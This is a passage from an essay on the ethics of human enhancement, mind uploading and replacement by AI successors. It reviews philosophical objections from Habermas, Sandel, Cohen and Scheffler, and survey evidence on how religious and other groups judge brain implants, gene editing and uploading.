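Defenders of enhancement often reply to such objections that people once called anaesthesia and in vitro fertilisation unnatural too. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a technology is wrong because it is new or artificial, but Leo and the Baptist delegates both explicitly welcome technology. Religious critics of "improving" humanity have sometimes been wrong, but they were right about compulsory sterilisation, which many educated people in the 1920s considered a scientific way to improve humanity. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1927, the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, was a Catholic, and three years later Pope Pius XI condemned such laws.

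### Habermas and Sandel on designing people

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based his objection on equality between generations. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, he argues that a child whose parents chose genetic enhancements before birth may later be unable to see themselves as the sole author of their life, because someone else's intentions shaped their body. A daughter can argue with her parents about the piano lessons they made her take and reject the ambitions behind them, but she cannot do the same with her genome. Habermas accepts genetic treatment for serious disease, since parents can presume that the child would agree.

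Habermas's argument is a good reason for caution about enhancing children, but it doesn't apply to an adult who takes a memory drug or decides to upload. It may apply to AI successors. Moravec's robots, whose makers design them to enjoy serving, are close to an extreme version of what Habermas feared. Even then, the argument shows only that the relationship between maker and robot would be unequal, not that humanity should survive.

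The argument's weakest point is the contrast between genes and upbringing. Nobody chooses their own genome, and it isn't obvious why leaving it to chance should be better than letting loving parents help shape it. Many people also find the effects of their childhood very hard to escape.

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the American philosopher Michael Sandel argues that enhancement expresses a drive to master human nature, which makes it harder to appreciate talents and children as gifts. He doubts that autonomy is the real problem. He also expects enhancement to weaken solidarity. People who regard their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with those who were less lucky. If everyone could choose their abilities, less able people might seem to have simply chosen badly.

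Sandel's argument covers adults as well as children, and it would presumably apply to uploading, which rejects the body a person was given about as completely as anyone could. It is less helpful against replacement. Sutton asks people not to feel entitled to the future, and a researcher who took this advice might build a successor from a motive like humility, which Sandel's appeal to gifts could even encourage.

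The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that people who want enhancement mostly want the good things it would bring, such as health or understanding, and need not care about mastery itself. Illness is also given, and Sandel doesn't think we should accept it. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, in which people who think raising human intelligence would be bad consider whether lowering it would be good. Under the test, those who reject both should explain why the present level happens to be the best one, or admit that they may just be used to it.

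Another common reply is that a ban would deny the choice to people who want it. People can condemn something without banning it, and Sandel's complaint about attitudes would be a strange basis for a criminal law. Habermas's argument supports legal limits more easily, because the child has not chosen anything. For adults, the reply is strong. If people do survive uploading, forbidding Anna to upload might mean making her die so that Ben's way of life can continue. Ben can fairly answer that her choice affects him too, since a village that most people have left may no longer have a school. But that seems to justify helping the people who remain, and it hardly justifies letting Anna die.

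### Cohen on keeping what already has value

G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher at Oxford, defended a kind of conservatism that directly answers the reversal test. In "Rescuing Conservatism", published in 2011 after his death, he argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. He distinguished valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is, like an old college or a painting, from valuing it because of one's own history with it. His example of the second was a worn pencil eraser he had used for decades.

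Cohen objected to treating valuable things as containers for value. Suppose human civilisation is worth 100 and a civilisation of AI successors would be worth 110. Someone who only wants to maximise value should make the exchange. Someone with Cohen's bias would refuse, and could still accept that the AI civilisation would be better. Refusing doesn't require partiality towards one's own kind, because a visitor from another planet could also think it wrong to destroy one precious thing to make another.

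Cohen's argument applies most clearly to replacing humans. It doesn't apply to creating digital minds alongside them, since nothing is lost. How strongly it applies to uploading depends on whether the person survives. If an upload is only a copy, uploading destroys an irreplaceable person and puts a duplicate in their place, which is what Cohen opposed. If the person survives but is changed, his bias toward keeping what already exists gives a weaker reason to object.

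But Cohen did not claim that the bias outweighs every possible gain, so a successionist could say that successors would be worth 100 million rather than 110. He also did not want to conserve bad things. A transhumanist can point out that dementia and the death of children are old features of human life that nobody should be attached to.

The bias also favours whatever happens to exist. Once AI successors had replaced us, someone who shared Cohen's outlook would have reason to protect them, and might object to harming them to bring humans back. We protect old cathedrals that replaced older churches, so this doesn't make the view incoherent. But it does mean that the judgment "this would be a catastrophe" might be correct when we make it and much less compelling to those who come later.

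Another reply is that humanity can be preserved without preserving its present biology. Cohen's view leaves room for this. A college can survive even though all its members and most of its rules have changed, and humanity might similarly survive many gradual changes to its genes. It is hard to say which changes would end humanity. Catholics have an answer, since they define a human being by the union of soul and body, though even they expect God to transform that body at the resurrection. A secular conservative needs a different test, perhaps whether the new beings would still have families, friendships and a shared memory of human history. By that standard, a community of uploads who raised children and told them about their grandparents might well count as human.

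### Scheffler on projects that need a future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also considered a world, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last generation is aging. Nobody in the second case dies early or loses a child to the disaster. Even so, Scheffler thought many people would lose interest in much of what they do. Cancer research might seem pointless if nobody would be alive to benefit from it, and so might political reform, scholarship or long-term planning for one's town.

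He inferred that the value people find in their present lives depends heavily on others living after them. In some respects it may depend more on the survival of strangers not yet born than on their own, since most people know they will die and carry on with their projects anyway. If he is right, the end of humanity would harm people who lived long before it, provided they saw it coming.

Replacement by AI is a less clear case than an asteroid strike, because the AI successors would still be there. A composer might be content if they loved her music, but a cancer researcher could take less comfort from successors who could not get cancer. The important issue is whether the successors would continue human projects or only have excellent projects of their own. Faggella hopes for kinds of value that humans cannot imagine, which by definition would not be ours. Scheffler's argument therefore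 counts more against Faggella's version of succession than against Moravec's, in which the robots are our "mind children".

Uploads could probably continue many human projects, but Scheffler had a separate worry about immortality. He argued that stages such as childhood and old age give our lives their shape, and that we value things partly because time is short and we can lose them. A being that never had to choose between two careers might not value either in the way we do. This argument resembles the religious view that death is given by God, but it doesn't depend on God. It mainly counts against living forever, so it would not rule out enhancement that made a 90-year life healthier, or perhaps even extended it to 200 years.

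Scheffler's asteroid argument relies on a guess about how people would react, and they may be more resilient than he expects. Susan Wolf, who commented on his lectures, suggested that the last generation might find meaning in caring for one another. She also pointed out that humanity will end eventually, and few people abandon their work over that. Scheffler could reply that an end in 30 years feels very different from an end in a billion. That is true, but it means some of the effect may come from how close the disaster is rather than from its ending everything.

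### Why happiness does not settle the matter

Suppose 8 billion humans with an average wellbeing of 7 out of 10 die out peacefully over a few centuries, and 80 billion artificial minds with an average of 9 take their place. Total wellbeing at any one time would rise from 56 billion points to 720 billion, and the average would rise too. The result is the same whether the newcomers are our grandchildren, our uploads or strangers, because the calculation includes only the number of minds and how well each is doing.

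Ben's complaint about 2200 is about losing something valuable, which can happen without making anyone worse off. A language can die out while the grandchildren of its last speakers live contentedly in another one. A survey of their happiness would show nothing wrong, but people who loved the language would still think something valuable had gone. Cohen's argument is about losses of this kind. Scheffler's is partly about wellbeing, but mostly that of people who lived before the change, and a measurement taken in 2200 would come too late to include them.

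The religious views go further, because contentment is not their standard. The International Theological Commission notes that any idea of development requires an ideal for judging progress and regression. Its own ideal is communion with God and with other people, so a perfectly contented person could still be missing the purpose of their life. If a technology removed people's wish for God, it might raise every score on a wellbeing questionnaire, and the commission would presumably consider their greater contentment part of the harm.

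A better measure of welfare could capture some of this. Philosophers who defend "objective list" theories think a good life includes things like knowledge, friendship and autonomy, whether or not a person enjoys them. A measure based on such a list would give a lower score to people kept happy but powerless by an AI system. It still wouldn't register the replacement of humans by artificial minds that had plenty of these things.

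The obvious objection is that if nobody in the new world is worse off, it is hard to say whom the catastrophe is bad for. Many philosophers think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On that view, the death of a language harms nobody once its last speakers have gone, and the same would be true of humanity. Scheffler can answer that the outcome is bad for us now, because we care about what comes after us. Cohen would more likely have denied that all value has to be value for someone. Both answers are reasonable, but they have different implications for a society that had gradually stopped caring whether humans continued. If the outcome is bad only for Scheffler's reason, there would be no loss in that society, whereas on Cohen's view there would still be a loss that the society had failed to notice.

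## How religious groups judge human enhancement and AI

Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements such as brain implants* (2022) reports how believers themselves judge human enhancement. It draws on a November 2021 survey of 10,260 US adults, 5,107 of whom answered questions about three technologies:

- *Brain implants.* Surgeons put a computer chip in the brain so that a person can process information far more quickly and accurately.
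- *Gene editing.* Doctors change an embryo's DNA to greatly reduce the baby's lifetime risk of serious disease.
- *Exoskeletons.* Workers in manual jobs wear a robotic frame, guided by built-in AI, that makes them much stronger.

Respondents had to say whether the widespread use of each technology is "meddling with nature" and crosses a line we should not cross, or is no different from other ways humans are always trying to better themselves.

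The researchers grouped people by religious commitment, an index of how important religion is to them and how often they pray and attend services. The 18% with high commitment attend services at least weekly, pray daily and consider religion very important. The 25% with low commitment seldom or never pray or attend services, and religion matters little or not at all to them. Another 56% fall in between.

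Among people with high religious commitment, 81% say brain implants cross a line, compared with 50% of those with low commitment. Most highly committed people (72%) say the same of gene editing, while most of those with low commitment (64%) accept it. Highly committed people are almost evenly split on exoskeletons (48% against, 50% in favour), which 78% of those with low commitment accept.

These are large gaps, but religious commitment explains only part of the opposition to implants. Among all adults, 63% say implants cross a line, and roughly three-quarters of those opponents have medium or low religious commitment. Even among the least committed quarter of Americans, half object.

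The forced choice also makes opinion look firmer than it is. Pew Research Center separately asked whether widespread gene editing would be good or bad for society, and let people say they weren't sure. Only 46% of people with high religious commitment called it a bad idea, although 72% had said it crosses a line. Some of the difference probably comes from undecided people who had to pick a side, since more than a third at every level of commitment were unsure. But a person can also consistently think that editing embryos is wrong even if it would make society healthier. The question about society is closer to asking whether a future would be good or bad.

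Neither option suits everyone. A transhumanist might want brain implants because they seem completely different from anything humans have tried before.

### Differences among Christians

White evangelical Protestants are the most opposed to implants, with 79% saying they cross a line, compared with about two-thirds of white non-evangelical Protestants, Black Protestants and Catholics. They are also the most opposed to gene editing, at 72%. Opposition is much lower among Catholics (51%), white Protestants who are not evangelical (54%) and Black Protestants (57%). Catholic opposition to gene editing is close to the national figure of 52%, despite the church's detailed teaching about the body.

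The order changes for exoskeletons, with Black Protestants objecting most (55%), ahead of white evangelicals (47%). The survey doesn't establish why, but some respondents may have been thinking more about their jobs than about the limits of human nature. The question was about manual jobs, and Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* found that 81% of Americans expect employers to lay off workers if exoskeletons become common. People with less education were also less enthusiastic about exoskeletons.

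Atheists are the only religious category significantly more likely to accept than reject each of the three technologies. But Pew Research Center reports that only 61% of atheists and 55% of agnostics accept brain implants, so a large minority of both groups side with evangelicals against them. Accepting implants is also different from wanting one, since no more than a third of people at any level of religious commitment would want a chip for themselves.

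The sample included Jews, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus, but too few of each to report their results separately. The American "religious gap" is therefore mostly between committed Christians and people with little or no religion.

### Does religion cause the gap?

In March 2016, 4,726 US adults had faced nearly the same choice. Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac (2016), in *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*, found that 65% of people with high religious commitment and 36% of those with low commitment thought brain implants crossed a line. By 2021 both figures had risen by about 15 points, and the gap between them had changed only from 29 points to 31. The two surveys described the implants somewhat differently, so the rise may not reflect a real change of opinion. But the gap is unlikely to result from the wording of one questionnaire, because it appeared in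 both.

In 2016, 64% of people with high religious commitment and 28% of those with low commitment objected to gene editing for babies, a difference of 36 points. After controlling for factors such as gender, race, age and education, Funk and colleagues still found a difference of 33%, presumably meaning percentage points. They don't name political party among these factors, so politics could still account for some of the difference.

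People's own explanations are more direct evidence that religion matters. The researchers asked the 30% who considered gene editing morally unacceptable why they did. Of these, 34% mentioned changing God's plan, and another 26% objected to disrupting nature or crossing a line. So roughly one American in ten volunteered an explicitly religious objection. For brain implants, some respondents mentioned the "mark of the beast", a sign that the Book of Revelation associates with the end times. Someone who objects for that reason holds a factual belief about what the chip is, and might not object to people becoming smarter.

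Religious belief can also be a reason to support enhancement. Participants in focus groups that accompanied the 2016 survey worried about "playing God", but some argued, much as the Mormon Transhumanist Association does, that God intended humans to make the most of their abilities. A 2013 Pew survey found only modest differences by religious affiliation and church attendance in views on treatments that would extend life by decades. Religious Americans seem to differ less from others on these treatments than on a brain chip, which is notable because escaping death is the central hope of many transhumanists.

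### Other countries

The gap between Christians and religiously unaffiliated people in the United States does not appear everywhere. *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 20 places in Europe, Asia, the Americas and Australia, conducted between October 2019 and March 2020. In the United States, 21% of Christians and 47% of unaffiliated people thought gene editing research was an appropriate use of technology. Unaffiliated people were more favourable than Christians in ten of the 20 places. But in France, 16% of Christians and 15% of unaffiliated people approved, according to Christianity Today's *Engineered in His Image?* (2020).

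In India, 57% of Hindus and 59% of Muslims considered the research appropriate, far higher shares than among unaffiliated Americans. But about half or more of Hindus and Muslims in Singapore called it a misuse of technology, and Muslims in Malaysia also tended to disapprove. These differences between countries suggest that Hindu or Muslim belief does not determine people's views of the research. Buddhists in Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were closely divided, as were Taoists in Taiwan. Funk and colleagues found that age was more consistently related to these views than religion was, with younger adults more favourable almost everywhere.

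In longer interviews in Malaysia and Singapore, many Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists liked the idea of editing genes to treat serious disease. Some worried that parents would try to westernise their children by giving them blond hair and blue eyes. A survey that offered only "appropriate" and "misuse" as answers would not have revealed this concern about cultural pressure.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. In the median country, 63% called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, but 70% said it would be appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, which doctors could hardly do without the research. Many people apparently objected to gene editing in the abstract, then changed their minds when asked about a sick baby.

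### From restoring abilities to adding them

The purpose of a technology often matters more than the religion of the person judging it. In a 2018 Pew survey reported by Christianity Today (2018), 72% of Americans and 57% of highly religious Americans supported gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. Support fell to 60% overall and below 50% among the highly religious when the purpose was to lower the risk of disease later in life. 80% of Americans and 94% of the highly religious said that making a baby more intelligent would take technology too far. Support in both groups was about 50 points lower for raising intelligence than for treating disease at birth, a difference more than three times the 15-point gap between the highly religious and the public on treatment.

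The 2021 survey found the same decline for all three technologies. Pew Research Center asked about several uses of each and let people say they weren't sure:

| Use | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Brain implant to help paralysed people move | 77% | 8% |
| Brain implant to turn thoughts into text | 32% | 34% |
| Brain implant to search the internet by thinking | 25% | 42% |
| Gene editing to treat a person's current disease | 71% | 10% |
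| Gene editing to make a baby more attractive | 5% | 74% |
| Exoskeleton for greater strength in recreation | 20% | 49% |

A majority of highly committed people (57%) favour gene editing to treat a current disease, as do 83% of those with low commitment. Only 26% of the highly committed accept it for preventing disease in babies. Objections to destroying embryos may explain part of that drop. The bioethicist Trevor Stammers, a former chair of Britain's Christian Medical Fellowship, told Christianity Today that most researchers consider it necessary to create and destroy embryos, which many Christians think unethical. Brain implants don't raise that problem, so the 31-point gap on implants is better evidence of attitudes to enhancement itself.

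People probably prefer restoration partly because of risk. A paralysed person might sensibly accept a 1% chance of brain damage to move again, while a healthy person would be risking a brain that already works. Among Americans, 78% think people would use implants before anyone fully understood their effects on health, and 52% think hackers would often get at users' information.

Restoration also has a natural stopping point, which enhancement lacks, because it aims for an ability that most people already have. Focus group participants worried that enhancement was a slippery slope towards "superhumans". But going beyond average health made little difference to Americans' support for gene editing. In 2016, 54% thought it appropriate if it kept people as healthy as the average person, and 52% if it made them much healthier than average. Support fell to 42% if it would make people far healthier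 than any human known to date.

A third reason is that enhancement, unlike restoring a patient's abilities, puts pressure on colleagues to keep up. In 2021, 60% of Americans said most people would feel pressure to get an implant if implants became widespread, and 57% thought implants would widen the gap between higher and lower earners.

The distinction between restoring and adding abilities explains only part of these judgments. Pew Research Center found that 77% favour exoskeletons that help firefighters lift more in emergencies, almost as many as favour them for people with physical limitations (79%), even though the firefighters would gain strength beyond the normal human range. Both uses meet an obvious need, and the wearer can take the device off afterwards. Permanence matters for implants too. In 2016, 51% said that irreversible effects would make a brain chip less acceptable, and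 only 8% said they would make it more acceptable.

None of these reasons depends on believing in God, which may be why acceptance also falls among the least religious. Religious people may have a further reason if they see healing as repairing what God made and enhancement as trying to improve on it. The surveys did not test these explanations against each other.

### Trust and fear of AI

The enhancement results date from 2021, before ChatGPT and the rapid progress in AI since then, and Pew Research Center lists no repeat of the questions. Barna, a research company that specialises in faith and culture, has more recent figures on religion, but they cover AI and not enhancement. It surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December.

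Practising Christians were more positive about AI than adults overall. Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports that 66% said AI is improving their lives and 62% that it is making the world a better place, compared with 53% of all adults on both questions. But 57% of practising Christians also called AI a threat, the same share as among all adults. Pastors were more likely to call AI a threat (72%), though 59% said it improves their own lives.

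Many practising Christians both trust AI on matters of faith and worry about it. According to Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians*, 48% of practising Christians would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually, compared with 12% of pastors. Among practising Christians, 34% consider spiritual advice from AI just as trustworthy as a pastor's. Yet 83% worry about AI misinterpreting scripture, and 65% about AI acting as a replacement for God.

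If these answers are accurate, the religious caution in the Pew surveys seems to be stronger when a technology changes the body, and is not a general dislike of technology. This would also fit the milder reaction to exoskeletons, the only one of the three devices that has AI built in and stays outside the wearer.

Bogus respondents might explain the high level of trust among practising Christians. Barna filled quotas online, and people who say yes to everything might also say yes to questions about churchgoing and so be counted as practising Christians. Among practising Christians, 62% said AI is making the world better and 53% said it creates more problems than it solves, so at least 15% must have agreed with both. Some of them may really be torn, but the two statements nearly contradict each other. Strong hope and strong fear also occurred together in 18% of Generation Z and 20% of millennials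 but only 2% of baby boomers, the kind of age pattern that bogus answers would produce. The high level of trust therefore needs confirmation from a probability sample. The pastors' answers don't show the same general readiness to agree.

### From a single technology to a whole future

Each of these questions concerns one technology in a society that otherwise resembles the present one. The world of 2200 combines many changes, which people might judge differently together than separately. A person could accept implants for paralysis, memory and work, and still be appalled by a world in which hardly anyone lives without one. Conversely, someone who finds implants distasteful might accept them if the alternative were to leave all important decisions to AI. The surveys did not ask about that trade-off or about uploading.

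The questions also leave respondents to guess how well the technology would work. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of heritable gene editing, points out in *What Does "the Public" Think About Heritable Genome Editing?* that the 2021 gene-editing questions all depend on the word "could". A respondent who doubts that the editing would be safe can give the same answer as one who would object even if it were safe, though more information might change only the first respondent's mind.

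The questions about widespread implants also don't specify consent, so people who object may be imagining compulsion, or they may object even if everyone chose freely. The 2016 focus groups broadly agreed that nobody should have an enhancement forced on them, and in 2021 Pew Research Center found that 53% would consider gene editing more acceptable if only consenting adults could have it. A vignette experiment could separate the two objections by telling half the respondents that everyone was free to refuse, then checking whether this reassures religious people as much as others.

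People can say that a technology "crosses a line" without expecting it to cause a catastrophe. In 2016, Funk and colleagues found that 34% of Americans thought elective cosmetic surgery takes technology too far, but presumably few of them see it as a threat to humanity.

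## Mind uploading: who approves and who condemns

Researchers have studied attitudes to uploading much less than attitudes to implants, and most of the work comes from psychologists at the University of Helsinki. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports a pilot and three further studies with 952 participants in total. All participants read a version of the same story, modelled on a description by Moravec.

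In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one, and a computer copies what each neuron does. When the machines finish, they shut down, the scientist's body goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements about him, for example that he acted irresponsibly or deserved punishment. The researchers averaged the nine or ten answers into a score from 1 to 7.

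This score reflects how readers judge one scientist's decision about his own life, in a world that otherwise resembles ours, rather than a whole future of uploads. Readers also learn that he wakes up, so the story assumes that Anna is right and people survive uploading. A reader could think he did nothing wrong and still agree with Ben about the world of 2200.

The last three columns below show how many points approval rose or fell with each one-point increase in a trait, after adjusting for the other traits in each study's final analysis:

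| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Science fiction | Purity | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 US online workers | Nothing | +0.10 | −0.25 | – |
| Study 1 | 160 Finnish library visitors | Where the mind goes | +0.24 | −0.23 | – |
| Study 2 | 221 Finnish library visitors | Whether the heart stops, and whether the story describes the scientist's feelings | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
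| Study 3 | 303 Finnish students | Nothing | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

In Study 2, a visitor with the highest possible science fiction score would approve about 1.7 points more on a seven-point scale, on average, than an otherwise similar visitor with the lowest. That difference is sizeable, but all the traits together explained at most about a third of the variation in approval, and just 9% among the students.

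### The destination and the body

In Study 1, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, depending on the version. The researchers thought readers might be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee, which seem more familiar. They found no significant difference and concluded that the destination is irrelevant, but that conclusion is too strong for such a small study. With about 40 people per version, a comparison of two versions would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about 40% of the time.

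Study 2 varied whether the scientist's heart stopped or kept beating, and whether readers learned how he felt afterwards, but neither detail made a significant difference. His brain activity stopped in every version, so the study could not test whether people object to the death of the original. Testing that would require a version in which the scientist lives on beside his upload, which Laakasuo and colleagues deliberately avoided because both would then have a claim to be the same man.

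### Science fiction, purity and disgust

In all four studies, people more interested in science fiction approved of uploading more. This makes a false positive unlikely, but doesn't show that science fiction changes anyone's mind. People who already like the idea of uploading may seek out stories about it, or a general openness to strange ideas may lead to both. Some visible advocates of uploading belong to LessWrong, an online forum devoted to better reasoning, so the researchers also measured in the pilot how much people enjoy analytical thinking. Those who enjoyed it more approved of uploading more, but the link disappeared after adjustment for purity.

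The purity scale measures how much weight people give to purity and decency when they judge right and wrong, and whether they consider chastity an important virtue. It predicted condemnation of mind uploading in all four studies. Sexual disgust, for example at overhearing strangers having sex, was a separate predictor in the two studies that reported it, but disgust at germs and dirt was not.

When the researchers asked how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were, the average answers were between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7, which suggests that opponents don't simply find uploading revolting. Laakasuo told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that his group had repeatedly found the link to sexual disgust but could not explain it (Dolan, 2021, *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*).

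Older people condemned the scientist more. In the Finnish library studies, approval was about 0.02 points lower for each year of age, or 0.8 points over 40 years, though most of the difference disappeared after adjustment for moral values and science fiction. None of the studies followed people over time, so they cannot show whether people turn against uploading as they age or whether younger generations are more used to the idea. We should expect approval to grow only if the second explanation is correct.

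Death anxiety is a weaker predictor of approval than later papers suggest. Only Study 2 measured it. Approval rose by 0.15 points for each one-point increase in anxiety, but the estimate fell to 0.11 and was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for sexual disgust.

Study 2 also reports that people who condemn suicide approve of uploading more, which the researchers take as evidence that people don't see uploading as a form of suicide. This seems to reverse the result. The paper describes high scores on its suicide scale as acceptance of suicide, with items such as the claim that people should have the right to take their own lives. If that description is correct, people who approved of uploading tended to be more tolerant of suicide. They may think that adults should decide what happens to their own bodies.

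### Religion in the United States and Finland

Laakasuo and colleagues report that religious Americans approved less of mind uploading, but that this effect did not appear in Finland. They suggest that religion means something different in a very secular country.

Before adjustment for moral values, each one-point rise in religiosity went with 0.18 points less approval in both the American pilot and the Finnish Study 1. After adjustment, the figure was 0.10 in the United States and 0.01 in Finland, but the Finnish estimate has a margin of about 0.17 either way, so it is compatible with the American one. Study 2 also measured religiosity, which could have helped clarify the comparison, but the researchers left that measure out of their analysis.

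The adjustment may also hide some of religion's influence. If churches teach people to value purity, and people who value purity condemn uploading, then adjusting for purity removes part of religion's effect, just as adjusting for lung disease would remove part of smoking's effect on lifespan. Consistent with this, concern for purity and authority accounted for the link between religiosity and condemnation in Study 1. But the data would look the same if people who care about purity were more likely to become religious.

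The American result is uncertain. *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy's February 2024 survey of 1,015 US adults, found that neither how important religion was to people nor their political ideology predicted support for developing uploading. This is surprising, given the 31-point gap between the most and least religious Americans on brain implants. The two American studies might have reached different results because Brewer and Cuddy measured religion with a single question, adjusted for many other traits, and asked about developing the technology, while the pilot asked about a man who had already used it.

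### Two papers, one sample

Two later papers from the Helsinki group report on the same 1,007 native English speakers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Both papers give the same average age, share of men and registration number, and according to the later paper, its data come from the earlier study. Agreement between the two papers therefore doesn't count as a replication.

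*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether mind uploading appeals to people with antisocial traits. Some writers on AI safety fear that it does, because an upload with superhuman abilities could be very dangerous if it had a ruthless personality. Participants answered 12 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to push a bystander off a footbridge to save several others, and completed personality questionnaires.

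The correlations with approval, on a scale from −1 to 1, were:

- −0.32 for sexual disgust
- 0.26 for utilitarian judgment, meaning willingness to harm one person to save more
- 0.18 for Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative outlook
- 0.15 for psychopathy

The researchers predicted the links with utilitarian judgment and psychopathy before collecting the data. The data supported the first link, but the second was weak and disappeared when they refined their analysis. They then tested Machiavellianism instead, so that result is exploratory and needs confirmation in a new sample.

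The effect is also small. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.18 would put about 56% of the more Machiavellian half of the sample in the more approving half, compared with 44% of everyone else. The paper concludes that its results support the fear about antisocial people, but they support it only slightly, because approving of a fictional scientist is very different from planning to upload oneself and seize power. The study also doesn't show that transhumanists are manipulative, since it didn't recruit them as a group. Conservatives were somewhat more opposed than liberals, but sexual disgust still predicted condemnation after adjustment for political orientation.

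Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, compared approval of mind uploading among people with different beliefs about death. Average approval was 4.58 among the 298 people who thought the conscious personality ends with the body, 4.21 among the 369 who were uncertain, and 3.91 among the 340 who believed it survives. The overall average works out at about 4.2. Even believers in an afterlife were nearly neutral on average, since the scale's midpoint is 4.

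In all three groups, approval was also lower among people who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things. People who both believed in an afterlife and felt strongly that they mattered approved least. The researchers suggest that such people have less reason to fear death, and so less need for technology to escape it. But they also point out that not needing something is a poor reason to condemn it. Believers may instead object because they think only God should decide when a life ends.

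Participants answered the afterlife question after reading the story, so the story could have influenced their answers. The researchers also grouped people who expect to be reborn on Earth with people who expect to exist forever without a new body. The result can't show whether these two beliefs lead to different verdicts, as the Hindu and Catholic texts might suggest.

### Other surveys

The survey by Brewer and Cuddy is the closest thing to an ordinary opinion poll on uploading. Average support was 1.72 on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), slightly below the midpoint, compared with 2.28 for making other planets habitable. The most frequent viewers of science fiction scored about 0.9 points higher than the least frequent. Following science and technology news predicted support even more strongly. Men and younger people were also more supportive, and people with higher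 incomes were less so.

The sample came from an opt-in panel, so bogus respondents could have created a false link between watching science fiction and supporting uploading. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because people who watched more television and films in general were no more supportive. Frequent science fiction viewers were not significantly more likely to think anyone will develop uploading, so they seem to differ from others mainly in whether they want it.

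There is very little evidence from outside Europe and North America. *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025) explored whether fear of death, religiosity, spirituality and personality predict acceptance of digital immortality among young people in China. It used cluster analysis, a mainly exploratory method, so it set out no hypotheses in advance. It describes the role of religion as uncertain, especially in Chinese society, because theories about religion and attitudes to death conflict. The Finnish and American results are therefore a poor guide to what people in China think.

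None of these studies compares the communities that disagree most publicly about uploading, such as transhumanists and the clergy. Someone who reads a lot of science fiction isn't necessarily a transhumanist, and someone who scores high on purity may not belong to any church.

### Which objections make a world of uploads a catastrophe

A low approval score does not reveal why someone condemns uploading. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked about reasons more directly. They showed 128 people from Prolific a website about two fictional uploads, with clips from a television comedy and a video game, and then asked them to rank their three biggest worries from a list. The first choice earned three points, the second two and the third one:

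| Worry | Points |
|---|---|
| Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
| Life would lose its meaning | 71 |
| Being just a copy or clone | 66 |
| Hacking or loss of privacy | 66 |
| Conflict with religious or spiritual beliefs | 64 |
| Conflict with natural laws | 57 |
| Unequal access | 49 |

The ranking is only suggestive, because the sample was small, there was no control group, and the clips may have made some dangers more vivid. But it shows that people object for very different reasons, and only some of these would make Ben's verdict on 2200 correct.

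The worry that an upload is only a copy has the gravest implications, because anyone who believes it would conclude, as a Catholic might, that most of humanity had died by 2200. Many who regard that as a catastrophe would change their minds if they came to believe that people survive uploading. Survival may also depend on how the procedure works. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) argues against the view that replacing neurons one at a time is better than scanning the whole brain at once. People who hold that view might approve of the Helsinki scientist and still condemn a world whose inhabitants had all gone through a scanner. Whether uploads count as survivors also affects the definition of existential catastrophe.

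Religious objections vary more. One of Thornton's participants said that God has a plan for their life and that they are only supposed to live for a certain time. A person with this view may think uploading is disobedient without thinking that it ends humanity. If uploads eventually die too, even a million years in a computer would only postpone the afterlife. Believers would judge uploading much more harshly if they thought it deprived people of salvation, because the loss would then be infinite. The surveys included no question about which of these objections believers have in mind.

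Impurity alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a future catastrophic. Many people think pornography is degrading, but few would say that a world full of it had lost most of its value. Someone could say that about a world of uploads if they thought living without a body corrupts everything a person does. The purity scale can't show how many people think this, because it measures general moral concerns and has no questions about uploading.

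Refusing a technology is also different from condemning everyone who uses it. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, asked 5,556 Americans about various enhancements, though not uploading. About 28% would refuse enhancements that improve health or productivity, however large the benefit. Yet only around 6% of all respondents wanted a ban, and most of those who would never use the technology did not want to forbid it to others. If people feel the same way about uploading, many who would hate to be uploaded could tolerate a world in which others had chosen it. The Helsinki score cannot separate these attitudes, because it combines statements about immorality with statements about punishment and the law.

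The unfairness objection is about who gets to upload, so it mostly disappears if everyone can. In the world of 2200, nobody forced the biological humans to stay behind. If a few rich people had instead uploaded first and used their abilities to rule everyone else permanently, that could well be a catastrophe. Anna could agree with Ben about that world, and also about one in which someone tortures the uploads, which was the biggest worry in Thornton's study.

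## Human extinction and replacement by AI: the public and AI researchers

If uploads are only copies, the world of 2200 came very close to human extinction. A disaster with a few survivors is nearly as bad as extinction if extinction is bad mainly because people die, but much less bad if extinction is bad mainly because humanity loses its whole future.

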